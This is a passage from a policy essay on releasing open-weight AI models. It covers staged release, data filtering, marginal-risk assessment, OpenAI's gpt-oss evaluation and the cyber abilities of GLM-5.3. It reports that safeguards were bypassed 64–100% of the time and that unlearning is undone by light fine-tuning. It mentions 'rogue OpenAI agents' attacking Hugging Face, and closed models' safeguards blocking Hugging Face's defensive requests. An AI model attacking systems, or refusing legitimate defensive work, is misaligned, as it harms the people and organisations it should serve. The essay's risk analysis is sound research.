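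GovAI proposed that an independent body representing several interests decide which researchers get access and how much. It suggested that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, then new, might take on this role. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed a similar neutral "staged release board" to choose who tries a model early. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after publishing unflattering results. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that access programmes could also widen existing inequalities between researchers. It recommends a standard procedure for granting access, which the National AI Research Resource might set in the United States.

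In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) object that release scales, structured access and staged release all describe choices developers make about their own models. They want regulators to sort AI systems into three tiers and decide who may use each. Systems for learning would have limited abilities and could be open to everyone. Systems for research and development would require more identification and monitoring as their abilities increased. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and nobody could publish their weights. Regulators would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record, and the most worrying of these four factors would determine its tier.

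The criticism fits Solaiman's scale, which describes developers' choices, better than it fits the other two proposals. Shevlane wrote that governments or other outside bodies could take over decisions about access. GovAI proposed an independent body to handle researchers' access and suggested that governments could require authorisation before large models are released. Toh and Jain go further in one respect, because their tiers would cover everyone, not just researchers. They propose coordinating between countries through a standards organisation like the one for internet protocols, but such an organisation cannot make a company adopt its standards.

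### From proposals to release procedures

By 2025 these ideas had entered general guidance on managing AI risks. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, list structured access and staged release among the controls developers should apply where appropriate. They also advise developers to revisit the main risk-management steps before each major decision to proceed, and to record which controls they considered and the reasons for their choices. Such a record would let an outsider check whether a company had seriously considered alternatives to publishing the weights.

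In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) call for tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. They argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. GovAI is more permissive, asking developers to withhold weights if they find a significant threat that the benefits do not outweigh. *Beyond the Binary* also points out that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It notes that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models with no public assessment against its own safety framework.

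*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed procedure. It was developed by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. Under the framework, a developer places each model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish the weights of a green model with documentation and ordinary safety measures. For a yellow model, it should use staged release, restrict access to vetted users, or offer an API while it considers whether to publish. It should suspend or postpone the release of a red model.

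To choose the zone, the developer has to consider what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning it, so an ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too risky in a model people can download. The threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself, so the same model might change zones over time. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on defences elsewhere.

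Tse and colleagues illustrate the middle course with the release of GLM-5.3. Because the model could be misused, vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Access then widened and an API became available, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations and other preparations were complete. This release was staged by access and left the irreversible step of publishing weights until last, whereas OpenAI had published weights from its first stage. Both releases ended in full publication, so neither is an example of a developer stopping because of what it learned at an earlier stage.

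### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Staged release and restricted access limit who can use a model's dangerous abilities. A developer can also try to build a model that lacks those abilities by removing hazardous material from the training data. If this works, the weights are safer to publish, and a leak does less damage.

Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences now available. They cite recent studies in which dangerous abilities were far harder to restore in models trained on filtered data than in models patched after training. The filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. By contrast, methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something tend to hide the knowledge without removing it. Researchers have undone the effects of leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

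Developers have to filter data before training, when they may not know what to remove. Researchers have yet to establish which training material produces which abilities, or how to identify that material reliably at scale. Filtering also applies to every user alike. Through an API, a developer can give a vetted virologist fuller access than the public gets, but a filtered model can't help her with material it never learned unless she supplies it. An attacker can also give the model the missing documents or connect it to a search tool, which lets it use dangerous information that it never learned in training.

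## The Carnegie agreement and how to judge the risk a release adds

In late April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment brought a group of experts to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy for several days to discuss open models. Eighteen people signed the resulting paper, which Carnegie published that July. They included staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, along with academics, policy researchers and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security. No one from OpenAI or a Chinese developer signed. The absence of Chinese developers matters more now that Chinese companies publish the most capable open models. Bateman and colleagues state that their points do not commit the signatories or their organisations to any action.

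### Seven points and a recommendation to slow down

Four of the paper's seven points concern what openness is. The signatories agreed that open and closed models both have legitimate roles and will continue to coexist. They treat openness as a spectrum, as Solaiman does, and say that publishing weights is not always necessary or sufficient for the benefits people seek from it. A closed model from a transparently run charity that supports users in poor countries might serve some of those aims better than a badly documented downloadable model that works well only in English. Publishing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do, though not always equally. The signatories also warn against equating open models with open-source software, partly because nobody can yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary code.

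The other three points concern release decisions. Developers should weigh the risks and benefits that a release adds to what already exists, and should test more capable models more rigorously. Their information will be imperfect, so each decision partly reflects how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. Developers should therefore at least reason consistently and explain their decisions publicly. The signatories also saw no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have.

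For some models, Bateman and colleagues recommend "precautionary friction", which means slowing a release through staging or structured access until people better understand its risks and benefits. They consider this prudent in many cases for frontier models, and also when a model's dangerous abilities could outpace the available safeguards, which they thought might already be true of a few models in 2024. Friction is milder than withholding the weights by default, which GovAI recommends for models found to be too dangerous, and it begins earlier, while nobody knows whether a model poses a serious threat. Bateman and colleagues do not say what finding should end the delay or turn it into a refusal to release the model.

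Outsiders may also find it hard to tell friction from ordinary business. According to the analyst firm RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, companies that delay releasing their weights now do so mostly for commercial reasons. Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days, and American ones often a hundred or more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks in its staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about as long as Chinese developers usually wait anyway.

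### What the signatories left open

The second half of the paper lists 17 open questions, several of which concern decisions that the seven points depend on. One is what form risk thresholds should take. A 2023 US executive order used the amount of computing used to train a model, which is specific but can be misleading about how dangerous the model is. Most thresholds that companies had published were too abstract for outsiders to know how a company would apply them.

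Bateman and colleagues also report disagreement about what better evaluations would achieve. Some hope that tests will show how close a model is to a danger zone. Others expect continued disputes about where that zone lies, which would force decision-makers to rely on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle. People with an interest in delay could exploit the gaps in the evidence, a tactic that has long hampered the regulation of tobacco and greenhouse gases.

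The signatories also did not settle who should set the standard for releasing a model. Companies know the technology but have money at stake, while governments have a public mission but are often slow and open to capture by special interests. One suggestion is that companies and civil society groups set up independent foundations to decide the standard. Another is to make developers buy large amounts of insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to discourage risky behaviour. The paper even leaves open how much it matters whether weights are published, because companies reveal little about how well they monitor their closed models.

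### Risk compared with what?

The idea of marginal risk came out of a dispute over evidence. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) argued that policymakers should ask how much open models add to the risk from closed models or from existing technology such as search engines. It found little evidence either way for many kinds of harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly did not make this comparison clearly. The LessWrong writer 1a3orn had found the same problem in some of GovAI's evidence on biological weapons.

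*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for assessing marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model openly adds. The assessor first specifies who might do what with the model. They then establish how serious that threat is without open models, and how well existing defences cope with it. Next they gather evidence of how much the model adds to the threat and consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Finally, they state their assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues think earlier research on open models was so contentious partly because different studies covered different steps. Two of their co-authors, Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, later signed the Carnegie paper, which adopted marginal risk and asked developers to estimate marginal benefits too.

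The risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline, and the Carnegie paper leaves that choice open. An open model might find software flaws only as well as a closed model already on sale. It would do this far better than a search engine but no better than the closed model, so an assessor who compares it with the closed model might approve the release. But the closed model's developer can refuse suspicious requests and ban customers, so attackers may still gain a lot from an open equivalent. If they can already download a similar model, most of that gain disappears. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that assessors often struggle to establish a shared baseline. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

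A baseline that moves with each release creates another problem. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that repeatedly adopting more permissive baselines can slowly raise people's tolerance for harm. Suppose a rule allows any model that is no more than 5% better at some dangerous task than the best open model available. If each release improved by the full 5%, every one would pass, but the tenth would be 63% better than the original model and the twentieth 165% better.

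Bateman and colleagues worry about a similar gradual change in AI's influence on society, but they do not connect it to their own test. They also suggest that each new release may add less risk as open models multiply. The total risk could still keep growing. A fixed limit would reveal that gradual increase, whether the limit is an absolute level of ability or a comparison with the tools available in a particular year.

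### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both an absolute limit and a marginal comparison before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous the model could become in biology and cybersecurity. They tested the ordinary model and a modified one, meant to represent what a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could produce. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk category OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the level of concern.

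The absolute limit was the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches it by giving beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical biological know-how, but scored lower on the company's other biology tests and in cybersecurity. On four more biology tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

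To judge the risk the release would add, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three leading open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology the modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, though often only slightly. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how and was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It clearly beat the other models on a new troubleshooting test and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek on the SecureBio tests. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not greatly advance it.

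OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, so this result does not contradict the studies in which more thorough filtering of dangerous knowledge worked.

The assessment is good evidence that gpt-oss added little to the abilities people could already download in August 2025. Its lead may have been smaller than it looked, because nobody modified the rival models in the same way. But the assessment does not establish that open models as a group posed little biological risk. The tests are substitutes for real attacks, and most of them use harmless questions. OpenAI was also already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a score near o3's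 did not guarantee a wide safety margin. Wallace and colleagues do not give a final verdict on the risk. A later developer could not justify releasing a stronger model just by showing that it was slightly better than gpt-oss, because the argument for gpt-oss also relied on its being below an absolute limit.

### How much time a delay gains

A developer achieves little by withholding its weights once rivals publish equally capable models, and how soon that happens depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched an open model's score on a general index. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had been at that level for 64 days. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because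 no better open model had appeared. Other flagship open models came out between 71 and 175 days after their closed equivalents.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

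The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose a developer has a model as capable as the best closed ones on sale and waits 12 months before publishing the weights, while its rivals carry on as usual. On Raschka's figure, comparable weights are public after about three months. For the remaining nine, withholding the model no longer keeps that level of ability out of circulation. In cybersecurity, comparable weights appear after six or seven months, so the last five or six months of the delay achieve little.

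Other estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier change the answer considerably. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general capability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity skills. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train their models to pass.

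| Estimate of the lag | Comparable weights public after | Rest of a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | About 3 months | About 9 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI (May 2026) | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| Private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months | 2–4 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 4–7 months | 5–8 months |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | 6–7 months | 5–6 months |

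All these figures assume that the lag stays the same, that at least one rival publishes its weights, and that models with equal scores are equally dangerous. If the developer's model is only as good as the best open one, a delay gains almost nothing, because comparable weights are already available. A developer with a private model well ahead of anything on sale may gain more than the table shows. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before any public model does.

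A delay of two weeks or even two months mostly avoids the problem, because it will usually end before rivals catch up. Waiting longer than rivals need to catch up helps only if other developers wait too. This strengthens GovAI's case for regulation that would require the whole industry to follow the same process.

Defenders can do a good deal in a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. The teams used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But defenders may be getting less time. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for newer ones.

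### Two judgements from 2024

The Carnegie signatories found no major open release that was clearly a mistake, but they called this judgement tentative because nobody yet knew how to assess a model's overall effects. The claim was also hard to disprove. Stanford HAI had already pointed to better-documented harm from open image models, which people had used to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Whether releasing those models was a mistake depends on how one weighs that harm against their benefits.

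GLM-5.3 is the most serious challenge to the judgement since then. Fasano and colleagues, who work for its competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it can also help defenders. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, which does not sell a rival model, provide more concrete evidence in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

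In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave automated detection of software vulnerabilities as an example of low marginal risk. They expected such assessments to change as models improved, and this one now looks outdated.

These findings come from tests, though, and publishing the weights also had benefits. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools. RedMonk recounts that when rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open GLM model to defend itself. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 has done more harm than good, so the 2024 judgement still stands. But this offers limited reassurance, because nobody can monitor what people do with the model on their own machines.

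The signatories' other judgement, that the two camps were converging, looks less well supported. In late July 2026, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter against restrictions on open models. By the end of the week 235 companies had signed it, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to RedMonk. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington then "debated a ban and declined it".

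OpenAI signed even though some of its senior staff were worried about open models. Earlier that month, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape" (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). In August its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Meta, whose Llama models were among the best-known open models in 2024, released Muse Spark as a closed model and later promised to publish its weights.

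Companies still mix open and closed releases, much as the signatories expected, and few argue for only one kind. They disagree about where to draw the line for the most capable models, a question the Bellagio meeting left unsettled. Rivalry between the United States and China now makes that question harder to resolve, because an American restriction on open models would also restrict Chinese competitors.
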